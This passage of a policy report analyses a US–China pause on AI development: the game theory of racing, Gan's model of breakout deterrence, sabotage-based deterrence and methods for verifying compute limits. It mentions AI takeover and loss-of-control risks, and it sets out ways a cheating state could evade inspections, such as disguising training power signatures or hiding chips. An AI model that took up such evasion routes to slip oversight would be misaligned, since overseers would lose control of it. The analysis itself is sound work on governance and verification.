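This is true for any risk below about 97%. But an average is a poor guide to such a gamble, and few people would accept a 97% chance of dying now for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years. Bostrom also deliberately counts only people already alive, and anyone who also cares about future generations has a reason to wait much longer. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who fears dying in an AI catastrophe before he turns 65, calls the paper's case for speed "abhorrent".

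The paper's more useful question is how long to wait if safety research is gradually lowering the risk. On Bostrom's assumptions, a person has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Suppose a year's delay would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, as in the August example. Their chance of living to see a safe superintelligence would rise from 25% to about 58%, so the delay is clearly worthwhile. If the delay would only cut the risk from 10% to 9%, that chance would fall from 90% to about 89%, and not waiting would be better.

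Bostrom's reasoning therefore supports a slowdown if Lifland's group is right about how great the danger is and how productive safety research would be. In most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is no more than a few years. Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that a wiser civilization would probably slow down considerably despite the harm to people alive today. He sees the hard question as whether real governments could do it well.

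A pause might also last longer than anyone intended. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investors' enthusiasm, which would be hard to revive once a pause had ended it. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear strange and compares it to that of a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, people would have a strong reason to restart, though perhaps after years of lost investment.

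### When to slow down

Bostrom thinks it is often best to develop highly capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Lifland and colleagues also think extra time is most valuable late in the process, when smarter AIs can help with alignment. This is a reason for the United States to wait until then before using its lead over China to slow down.

Westover compares that approach to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, even though the brakes may work less well than expected. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If he is right about the timing, saving the lead for later would gain little.

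### What if the danger is overstated?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal technology". Like Jeffrey Ding, they expect it to take decades to change the world, because businesses and public institutions adopt new tools slowly. They also expect people to remain in control, and would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict who can build AI. If they are right, a slowdown would delay useful products to prevent an unlikely disaster.

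The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that within 2 to 10 years, recursive self-improvement will produce models that can do what Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that the main disagreement about AI risk is now about how quickly AI will transform the world. Many people who aren't very worried also expect human-level AI soon, but they think it will take a long time to transform the physical world.

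METR's November report supports the AI Futures Project's view of the speed of research, although METR's estimate of Anthropic's speedup ranges widely, from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute a 1.7-fold speedup to AI and now expect full automation of AI research in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows it down. These findings don't show that hospitals or factories will change quickly, but the attack on Hugging Face showed that an AI that can break into computers can do harm before anyone adopts it.

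People who disagree about the danger could still support the same rule. Lifland and colleagues suggest barring companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. This would delay progress most if self-improvement is fast, and very little if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

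## Whether a deal would survive the temptation to cheat

If the United States and China agreed to pause, each could still gain by continuing in secret, because a country that advanced while its rival stood still might win a decisive lead. Many opponents of a slowdown conclude that no deal could last. Whether they are right depends on how dangerous the race is, how likely cheating is to be caught, and what happens when it is.

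### When racing pays whatever the other side does

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore betray each other, and both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organization RAND, works out when an AI race has this structure. In its model, two countries each choose whether to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) carefully or race to build it. AGI here means AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Racing makes a country more likely to come first, but if either country races, both face extra danger.

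In a made-up example, coming first is worth 10 points to a country and coming second is worth 2. If both countries race or both hold back, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one races, its chance is three in four. If either country races, the harm from the danger is subtracted from both countries' scores.

| Choices | Payoffs if the danger costs 1 | Payoffs if the danger costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
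| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races alone | 7 for the racer, 3 for the other | 5 for the racer, 1 for the other |
| Both race | 5 each | 3 each |

When the danger subtracts 1 point, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 5 points instead of the 6 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the danger subtracts 3 points, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, because it gets 6 points instead of 5, but a country that expects its rival to race should still race.

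Game theorists call this second situation a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, and a hunter who doubts the other will settle for a rabbit. Both countries want the same outcome, but each needs to be confident that the other will cooperate.

In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

where *A* is the value of coming first, *B* the value of coming second, *x* the chance that a careful country beats a racing one, and *c* the cost of the danger. The left side is what a country gains by racing alone. In the example it is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the answer changes when the danger costs more than 2.

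### How much fear is enough?

An online essay, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), calculates how likely disaster must be for mutual restraint to be stable. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. A country that builds it alone either wins or loses control of it, which is a disaster for everyone. If the disaster is as bad as winning is good, restraint is stable only when the chance of disaster is above 50%. If the disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%.

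Amodei's odds of 10 to 25% would therefore make restraint stable for anyone who thinks a catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, if the odds are 10%, or three times as bad, if they are 25%. Most people would probably think extinction is that bad. But one reader of the essay points out that superintelligence might save a leader from dying of old age, which could make that leader value winning enormously.

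Whether a deal would survive depends on what the leaders believe about the danger. If Trump thinks the danger is a hoax, then to him the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and he should expect any agreement without strong enforcement to fail.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing to build superintelligence should make its supporters more afraid of the race. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed country. Losing control of something that powerful would threaten the country that built it, and a rival that expected it to be built might attack first. The argument is persuasive about how bad a failure would be, but it doesn't establish how likely one is. A government that trusted its engineers could accept the argument and still race.

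Katzke and Futerman also argue that verification, or checking that the other side is complying, does not have to be perfect. The more a government fears superintelligence, the less sure it needs to be that its rival will hold back. In the example above, a country that puts the danger at 3 should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will, but the threshold falls to 20% if it puts the danger at 10.

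*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Suppose that two equally advanced countries have a good idea of what it takes to build superintelligence, and that the winner takes everything. By the paper's formulas, mutual restraint becomes stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than about nine times as bad, a country should stop even if its rival races. These thresholds assume equal countries, but the US and China may differ in strength.

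When one country is well ahead, there is also a range of conditions in which the leader prefers to pause while the follower prefers to race in the hope of overtaking it. Johnson fears China would do essentially that.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments have become more worried. Much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, before Trump's remarks, and includes an executive order by President Biden and the Bletchley summit. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

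Earlier research suggests that transparency can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled teams that could gain speed by cutting safety, and found that hostility between teams and knowledge of their capabilities both raised the danger. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that such knowledge leads countries to compete less if it reveals a wide gap, but to cut safety drastically if it reveals that they are close. Inspections could therefore make a later race more reckless if they revealed a near tie and the deal then collapsed.

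### Why a six-month lead can last twelve months

Gan starts from the harder case, in which the race is a prisoner's dilemma and each country will cheat if it would gain by cheating. Gan then asks how much monitoring would remove that gain, and how long both countries would be willing to pay for the monitoring.

Whether a deal would survive the temptation to cheat depends on how quickly a follower could catch up with a leader that had stopped. In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up know-how from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it adds less progress as the gap narrows.

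To illustrate, suppose the follower is 30 units behind and covers five a month, one from its own research and four from diffusion. That puts it six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower covers nearly five units in the first month. When 15 units remain, diffusion supplies only two a month, so the follower covers three. By the end it covers barely more than one. The time to catch up is

ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

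where *u* is diffusion divided by the follower's own research, here 4, and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, here 4/30. The result is about 12 months, twice the original lead.

A follower that relied entirely on its own research would keep covering five units a month and catch up in six.

### How much monitoring would deter a breakout

A breakout is a secret advance by one party to an agreement, meant to win a decisive lead before the others respond. Gan gives each country these payoffs before the cost of monitoring, with the leader's payoff first:

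| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

To get these numbers, Gan values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. The countries share control equally unless one breaks out and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing costs 0.2 and developing AI costs 0.8. Mutual restraint therefore pays

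(1 − 0.1) × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

and a successful breakout pays

(1 − 0.2) × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

Without monitoring, each country would break out, and both would end up with 1.0.

Now suppose inspectors might discover the breakout. The victim would then resume development, because racing pays 1.0 and waiting pays only 0.6. The cheat would get 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of getting caught in time is *q*, cheating pays no more than complying when

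1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*) ≤ 2.5

which means that *q* must be at least 32%. At the start of the pause, the victim has 12 months to respond. Inspectors who would take 31 months on average to find a secret program have a 32% chance of finding it within those 12 months, so that much monitoring is enough.

This is a low bar, and meeting it would deter only a government that weighs the odds as calmly as Gan assumes. A government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that chance to 10% would require inspectors to find a secret program in about five months on average.

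In Gan's example, neither country would pay for monitoring fast enough to make cheating unlikely to succeed. Each gains 1.5 from mutual restraint instead of a race, so it would spend no more than 1.5 on monitoring. At the price Gan assumes, that pays for inspectors who take 18 months on average to detect cheating. This is fast enough to make cheating not worth the risk, even though it might well succeed.

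### Why the deal gets harder to keep

Both countries stop improving their AI systems during the pause, but they keep adding compute, which doubles every six months in the model. A country that breaks out later in the pause therefore has more chips and catches up faster, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed. Its rival has less time to respond, so inspectors must work faster.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Slowest inspection that still deters, on average |
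|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months |

In this example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after month 18.9 because the two countries won't pay for anything faster than 18 months. By then, a follower could catch up in 6.9 months. At month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both governments would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

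Gan shows how other assumptions would move that date:

| Change to the example | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | No deal |
| A country needs two months to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
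| Diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's initial progress, down from 81% | 8.0 |
| The countries are equally capable, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equally capable, and a six-month lead is decisive | No deal |

Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's model, it lowers the chance of catastrophe under mutual restraint from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Breaking out becomes a little less tempting, and both countries will give up a little more to prevent it.

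If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation does not fail at month 31.8, because the pause in the example lasts 36 months and too little of it remains by then for a breakout to succeed.

The clock's speed depends on how fast compute grows, so limiting chip production would slow it. Plan A would speed it up by adding chips. Plan A would also let other companies catch up with the frontier, and in Gan's model a deal between near equals is harder to keep.

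### How much safer a joint pause would be

Gan separately simulates how much the agreement would reduce the risk if both countries kept it. The simulated chance of catastrophe is 80% when both race at full speed. A joint 12-month pause, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 27%.

A pause by the leader alone would do almost as well, at 29%, but it could last at most 12 months before the follower overtook the leader. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer.

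Gan's simulation ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With a 24-month pause, the result depends heavily on what happens after one country builds such AI. If that country can make the other's AI safe or stop it, the chance of catastrophe falls to 7%. If the other country continues its own, less careful program, the chance is 79%. That is lower than the 99% Gan gets for a race under the same assumption, but a pause would still prevent few catastrophes unless the agreement also covered what happens after development resumes. Having the slower country adopt the leader's safety methods would help.

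### What Gan assumes

The basic point about the clock is convincing, because more chips make a secret program faster. The dates are much less reliable. Gan acknowledges choosing the value of survival, the value of control and the cost of monitoring without evidence. The lead, the catch-up time and the risk at full speed are the AI Futures Project's judgments.

Those judgments are consistent only if the follower's own research is very weak, equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute. That seems low for China, and the deal would fail earlier if China's own research were stronger.

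In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day and goes undetected still finishes second, because it has no one to learn from once it is ahead. The leader resumes on schedule after 36 months and finishes first, in month 39.6. The example also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive win, but that would be true only if the follower benefited quickly, for instance from a military advantage it could use before the pause ended.

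Gan's model leaves out false alarms and any military secrets that inspectors might learn, both of which would make agreement harder. It also leaves out regular renewals of the deal, which could make agreement easier by giving each government a reason to protect its reputation.

The risks used in the payoffs are also far lower than those in the simulation. If Gan uses the simulated risks, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At first, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so the threat to resume development doesn't deter it. After six months of safety research, the danger has fallen enough to make the threat believable.

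Fear therefore makes racing less attractive, as in the trust dilemma, but it can also make governments unwilling to race as punishment if the other side breaks the deal.

### Could a pause last five years?

Plan A includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any version of the example above. If compute kept doubling every six months, the two countries would have about 250 times as much after four years. By Gan's equations, a follower could then catch up in about two months, and deterring it would cost more than three times what the two governments would pay.

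These numbers are probably too pessimistic for Plan A. Gan assumes that a cheating country can secretly use its whole AI program, including all the chips it added during the pause. Under Plan A, a secret project would have only the chips inspectors had missed, which is why the AI Futures Project expects a breakout to take more than a decade.

Plan A also includes a harsher penalty. In Gan's example, a country caught cheating goes back to an ordinary race, which is worth 1.0. If it would instead lose most of its compute and end up with nothing, a 22% chance of getting caught would be enough to deter cheating, down from 32%.

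A five-year pause is therefore possible only if inspectors can account for nearly all new chips, or if monitoring gets cheaper about as fast as computing power grows. A shorter pause with scheduled renewals would be less risky, because governments could adjust the inspections or openly end the deal before a breakout became attractive.

### Deterrence without a treaty

States might restrain one another even without a signed agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which no state would make a bid for AI dominance because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

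*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could begin with cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a rival's model, and escalate to destroying data centers or chip factories. According to the paper, this is a possible default outcome, because a state might fear both a rival winning the race and a rival losing control of its AI. The threat of sabotage alone could persuade countries to limit their own AI development.

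Sabotage may be a more credible threat than resuming the race. A government that thinks racing would probably kill everyone may be unwilling to race to punish a country that cheats. It might still be willing to disable that country's data centers, since that would leave one fewer dangerous project.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the system is unlikely to be effective or stable. It works only if rivals can recognize dangerous progress in time to stop it, and only if an attack actually prevents superintelligence. A data center training a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one serving customers. Destroying the data center would still leave the researchers, their algorithms and any copies of the model stored elsewhere. Wildeford is also skeptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

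Nuclear deterrence is simpler than MAIM because a country that suffers a nuclear attack knows it and can retaliate afterward. Under MAIM, a country has to strike before its rival develops a dangerous AI, so it must decide how close to let the rival get. If the two governments set different limits, one could cross the other's without meaning to.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends MAIM by arguing that no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into permanent dominance. On this view, superintelligence creates a danger of conflict whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and clear rules could reduce that danger. This is a plausible prediction of how frightened governments would behave. But governments would still have to agree on which AI development is off limits and let rivals check that nobody is doing it, which would take much of the same cooperation as a treaty.

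A miscalculation could lead to war between nuclear powers. Katzke and Futerman warn that a government might risk a limited attack, with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, believing that the other side would not escalate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would by itself make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. A campaign of sabotage would add to that risk, because Taiwan's chip factories would be an obvious target.

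## Whether compliance could be checked

In Gan's example, a deal holds at first even if inspectors need 31 months on average to find a secret program. Inspectors would have to check that known data centers are not running forbidden training, that neither country has a large stock of hidden chips, and that nobody is doing forbidden research elsewhere.

Most plans for checking compliance start with chips. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues point out that chips are physical objects that governments can control, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six methods: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence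 gathering.

In principle, any one of these methods could expose a secret program, so a government that cheats would have to defeat all of them. If three methods each had an independent 50% chance of detecting the program, it would escape all three one time in eight. The real chance of escape is probably higher, because a government that controls a site also controls the people who work there and can undermine several methods at once.

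### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers. Several small sites can train a model together, and secret sites may be hard to find, but only a few companies make the chips. As in MIRI's later draft agreement, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a data center. They would also count the chips already there and install cameras to confirm that none leave.

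Inspectors could count AI chips in much the same way as they check nuclear material. Countries declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors regularly check the declarations (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023). Counting chips requires no new technology, so it could start at once, but inspectors would need access. Refusing access would be a warning sign, and an agreement could treat it as a violation.

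Counting works less well for the many chips that left the factory long ago. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls the size of that total an unanswered question. Beijing may not know it either, because a company that bought smuggled chips has a reason to keep quiet about them even if the government wants to make an honest declaration.

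### What 10,000 hidden chips could do

Plan A estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of chips worldwide. At that rate, about 10,000 of those 660,000 chips would stay hidden. The number could be much higher, because smuggled chips are harder to trace than most.

To see what a secret project could do with 10,000 H100s, take a training run of 10²⁶ operations. That was the size above which President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump later revoked, made companies report a run to the government. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and suppose that training achieves 40% of that. The run would take

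10²⁶ / (10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about nine and a half months. A real project would need longer, because it would also use chips for experiments.

Better algorithms would shorten the training run. The last two columns show how long an equally capable model would take to train after one year of algorithmic progress, first at the rate Scher and colleagues cite and then at the lower end of MIRI's faster estimate.

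| Hidden H100s | Today | A year later, compute needed down by two-thirds | A year later, compute needed down 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 2.6 years | 6 months |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 3.2 months | 18 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 2 days |

An agreement that restricted research would slow this progress. But if the faster rate continued for a year, missing 1,000 chips would become nearly as bad for inspectors as missing 10,000 or more at the start.

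Inspectors can do the same arithmetic for data centers they know about, a method researchers call compute accounting. They multiply the number of chips by the hours in the period, then subtract the chip-hours used for work that the operator has declared and they have checked. Confirming most of a large site's work isn't enough, because the remainder could still exceed the limit. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the operator could account for only 68 million, the other 4 million would be enough for about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, several times the ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement.

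### Security features inside chips

Inspectors could check a chip's location without visiting the data center. The chip would answer messages from servers in known places, and since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within two milliseconds of the message being sent must come from less than 300 kilometers away. But the chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. They expect chips would first need better protection against tampering.

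Developers could also use the chips themselves to prove what is running on them. Nvidia's H100 has a mode called Confidential Computing, which runs a program in a sealed-off environment that even the chip's owner can't look into. A developer could use it to show inspectors certain facts about a program without revealing the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the technology as still needing research, mainly because current versions don't work across many chips at once, and a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands. Proving which model produced a particular answer is easier, and *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that companies could comply with a requirement to do so within two to three years.

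Rival governments would have to trust whoever made the chips. China would need to believe that Nvidia had not helped Washington forge the proofs, and Americans would have the same worry about Huawei. MIRI's Cankaya writes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture in ways that are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

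Features inside chips therefore look more useful for enforcing a country's own laws than for a treaty between rivals. They also do little about chips already sold. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of add-on, a secure processor in a tamper-proof case, in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. There has been little visible progress on it since.

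### Power meters

Inspectors can supply and guard their own meter on a data center's power cable, so they don't have to trust the chips. During training, the chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a steady rhythm that serving customers does not produce.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this on simulated data centers. Their method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate. Of eight ways to disguise the rhythm, the only one that worked was to vary wildly how much work the chips did in each cycle. This hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, training disguised this way also needed roughly two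 to four times as much compute to produce an equally good model.

These results are encouraging, but nobody has repeated them with a real data center. Other equipment with a similar cycle could also set off the alarm.

A power meter is much worse at showing how much computing took place, because operators can change how much energy each operation uses. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, measured Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much hidden work could go undetected by power readings. In the worst case, it was 116% of the chips' full capacity for the declared kind of work. The figure can exceed 100% because an operator can do the hidden work in a faster, less precise number format. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9%.

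If the 5.9% figure held for a data center with 100,000 H100s, the operator could secretly complete the run of 10²⁶ operations in about six and a half months.

### Re-running samples of declared work

Inspectors can check an operator's account of its work by repeating some of it and comparing the results, but they need a record that the operator can't change afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway for all the data that enters or leaves a data center. The gateway computes hashes of this data, which are short codes that change if anyone alters it, and sends inspectors only the hashes. Inspectors later pick some at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data for a re-run in a secure facility.

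A small sample is enough. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *n* of them, their chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a site's operator falsifies one record in every 1,000, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching them, whether the site produces a million records or a trillion.

AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they handle together, so a cheat could previously blame rounding when results didn't match. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a simple remedy in which the operator records the number of requests in each batch so that inspectors can reproduce the output exactly.

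The gateway is meant to stop anyone from getting a finished model out of the data center unnoticed, so guards also have to make sure that nobody carries the model out on a disk or connects a hidden cable. The gateway does not stop a forbidden run inside the data center. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Cankaya's fuller design is meant to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%, and to be installed within weeks or months. These are goals from a working draft in which Cankaya asks readers to find mistakes, and nobody has built the whole system.

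False alarms could be a serious problem. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of workloads a day. If an ordinary fault spoiled even one check in a million, there would be a mismatch every day, and neither government could treat each one as a treaty violation. But if they got used to ignoring mismatches, they could miss real cheating. The governments would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches, and test the system long enough to learn its usual faults.

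### Limiting the traffic that training needs

In 2026, engineers tested a simpler approach that limits how much data can pass between groups of chips. Chips that serve customers send and receive little more than text, while chips that train a large model together have to exchange updates to the whole model after every step. For DeepSeek's R1 model, each update is about 1.3 terabytes. Sending one at a limit of one megabyte a second would take more than two weeks, whereas a training step normally takes around ten seconds. An operator could keep selling access to old models within the limit, but training a big new one at a useful speed would mean breaking it and setting off an alarm.

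Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested a limit on traffic between two servers with two A100 chips each. Training sent two to three gigabytes a second between the servers. Generating images, the permitted use with the most traffic, peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. They also tested DiLoCo, a training method in which groups of chips work separately and compare results only occasionally. DiLoCo cut the traffic by about 99%, but the limit still worked. The engineering firm Amodo Design built a similar limit into server equipment at about the same time, and has also prototyped devices that copy network traffic for inspection.

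Four older chips are very different from a data center with 100,000 new ones. Training methods that need even less traffic could also weaken the limit. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* also points out that much of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through practice, consists of running the model, so a cheater could run the practice on monitored chips and update the model at a small hidden site.

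*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a related check, in which inspectors would confirm that a data center's work splits into separate jobs, without the operator revealing confidential information. Serving customers naturally splits up this way, but according to the paper, frontier training can't.

Traffic limits work better for a halt than for Plan A or Amodei's pacing. A halt forbids nearly all large training, so inspectors only need to distinguish training from other computing. If companies may still train up to a ceiling, inspectors have to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training, which probably means re-running parts of the training runs.

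### Spies, interviews and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies already gather information without a treaty or the other side's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses the arms-control term "national technical means" for methods that need little or no access. These methods can show the broad outlines of a country's AI program, such as its investment in chips and power, but they are much less reliable for finding out what the computers are calculating.

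They could also miss a fairly small site. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would draw perhaps 15 megawatts, an amount that an existing factory could plausibly use for something else. A government that learned about the site from a spy might not be able to prove that it existed without exposing the spy.

People inside the program could tell inspectors more. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. If only 20 people know, the chance is about 18%. A government would choose loyal people and threaten them, so each person's chance of reporting might be far below 1%.

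Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews the methods closest to ready, because governments have used both before and neither needs new hardware. Inspectors could look for contradictions between employees' accounts, but nobody knows how well this would work against people who have rehearsed their answers. These methods may also get weaker as AI improves, because a secret project would need fewer people who could reveal it if AI systems did most of the research.

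### Research that uses few chips

Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Nearly all of these methods would miss a few researchers looking for a better algorithm on a handful of chips. Limiting traffic or metering power at a large data center would not reveal an idea that someone works out on a whiteboard.

Outsiders can sometimes notice that research has gone secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. A similar silence would reveal less in AI, because the leading American companies already keep much of their research secret. Plan A would require companies to publish their research, so a halt in publication would be suspicious.

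Inspectors therefore can't be sure of finding hidden research, but they can make it less useful, because a better algorithm produces a dangerous model only when somebody runs it on enough chips. The number of chips needed falls as algorithms improve. Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms will improve quickly and that developers will be able to train across many small data centers, but still think governments could check compliance with rules on AI development. Under those assumptions, their plan would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones.

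### Military sites and trade secrets

Inspectors who can see enough to confirm that a country is complying may also see things it wants to hide. Friedman objects that Plan A's "trustless" system still requires each government to trust that the other won't use inspections to spy. That's true, but good equipment can reduce how much trust they need.

The danger depends on what could leak. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that smuggling out a fairly small model of 70 billion parameters would take more than three years at five kilobits a second. It therefore treats small leaks as acceptable when the aim is to stop an operator from moving models in or out. But a one-page description of a secret algorithm would leak in about five seconds at the same speed, so the rooms where inspectors' computers handle a company's data need much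 tighter protection than the rest of the site.

Cankaya proposes putting at least three sets of computers in such a room, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. All would receive the same data, and nothing would leave the room until they agreed on a verdict. The room might need only three racks, so guards could watch it closely. Nuclear researchers have used the same principle to build devices that measure a warhead and show inspectors only whether it passed.

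RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that operators can already build sites with one-way data links using proven technology. RAND wants to protect AI models from foreign governments, but companies might also be more willing to admit inspectors to a site that is hard to steal from.

Military data centers are the hardest to inspect. If an agreement exempted them, a government could move its forbidden training there, but including them would require each country to let its main rival's inspectors near computers that may hold war plans. Governments could reduce the problem by keeping large AI clusters away from other secret facilities. Inspectors could then count the chips and install limits on network traffic without looking at the software, although some generals would surely still object.

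Harack and colleagues expect that rules for AI inside weapons would remain very hard to check even after five years of serious work. This matters less for a slowdown, because developers don't train frontier models on the computers inside weapons.

### How long preparation would take

According to the Oxford report, rules about what data centers compute can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort, or perhaps after only a few. Plan A allows one to two years for its monitoring technology. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but that close physical access could often take their place. On that view, governments could soon check compliance with many agreements if they let inspectors in.

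The estimates differ partly because they cover different tasks. Building a gateway that works in a laboratory may take months. It will take much longer to show that the gateway can withstand a hostile government's best hackers, to manufacture thousands of units, and to get Washington and Beijing to accept the design. The 2026 prototypes have shortened the laboratory work but done little to speed up the other tasks.

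A deal signed in early 2027 would therefore probably begin by closing data centers, though some could stay open to serve customers if inspectors disconnected the cables that training needs. A deal that let companies keep training under supervision would have to wait for better tools for checking compliance.

Governments can start developing verification tools without an agreement. The Washington think tank IFP wants CAISI and industry to form a consortium that would develop the technology, set up test sites and arrange the construction of a fully verifiable data center. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor another country's compute without its help, which would be useful to the United States even if China never signed an agreement.

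## What Washington and Beijing have agreed, and what could bring them further

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. They had not agreed to limit AI development in any way, and until they do, inspectors have nothing to check.

### The September summit

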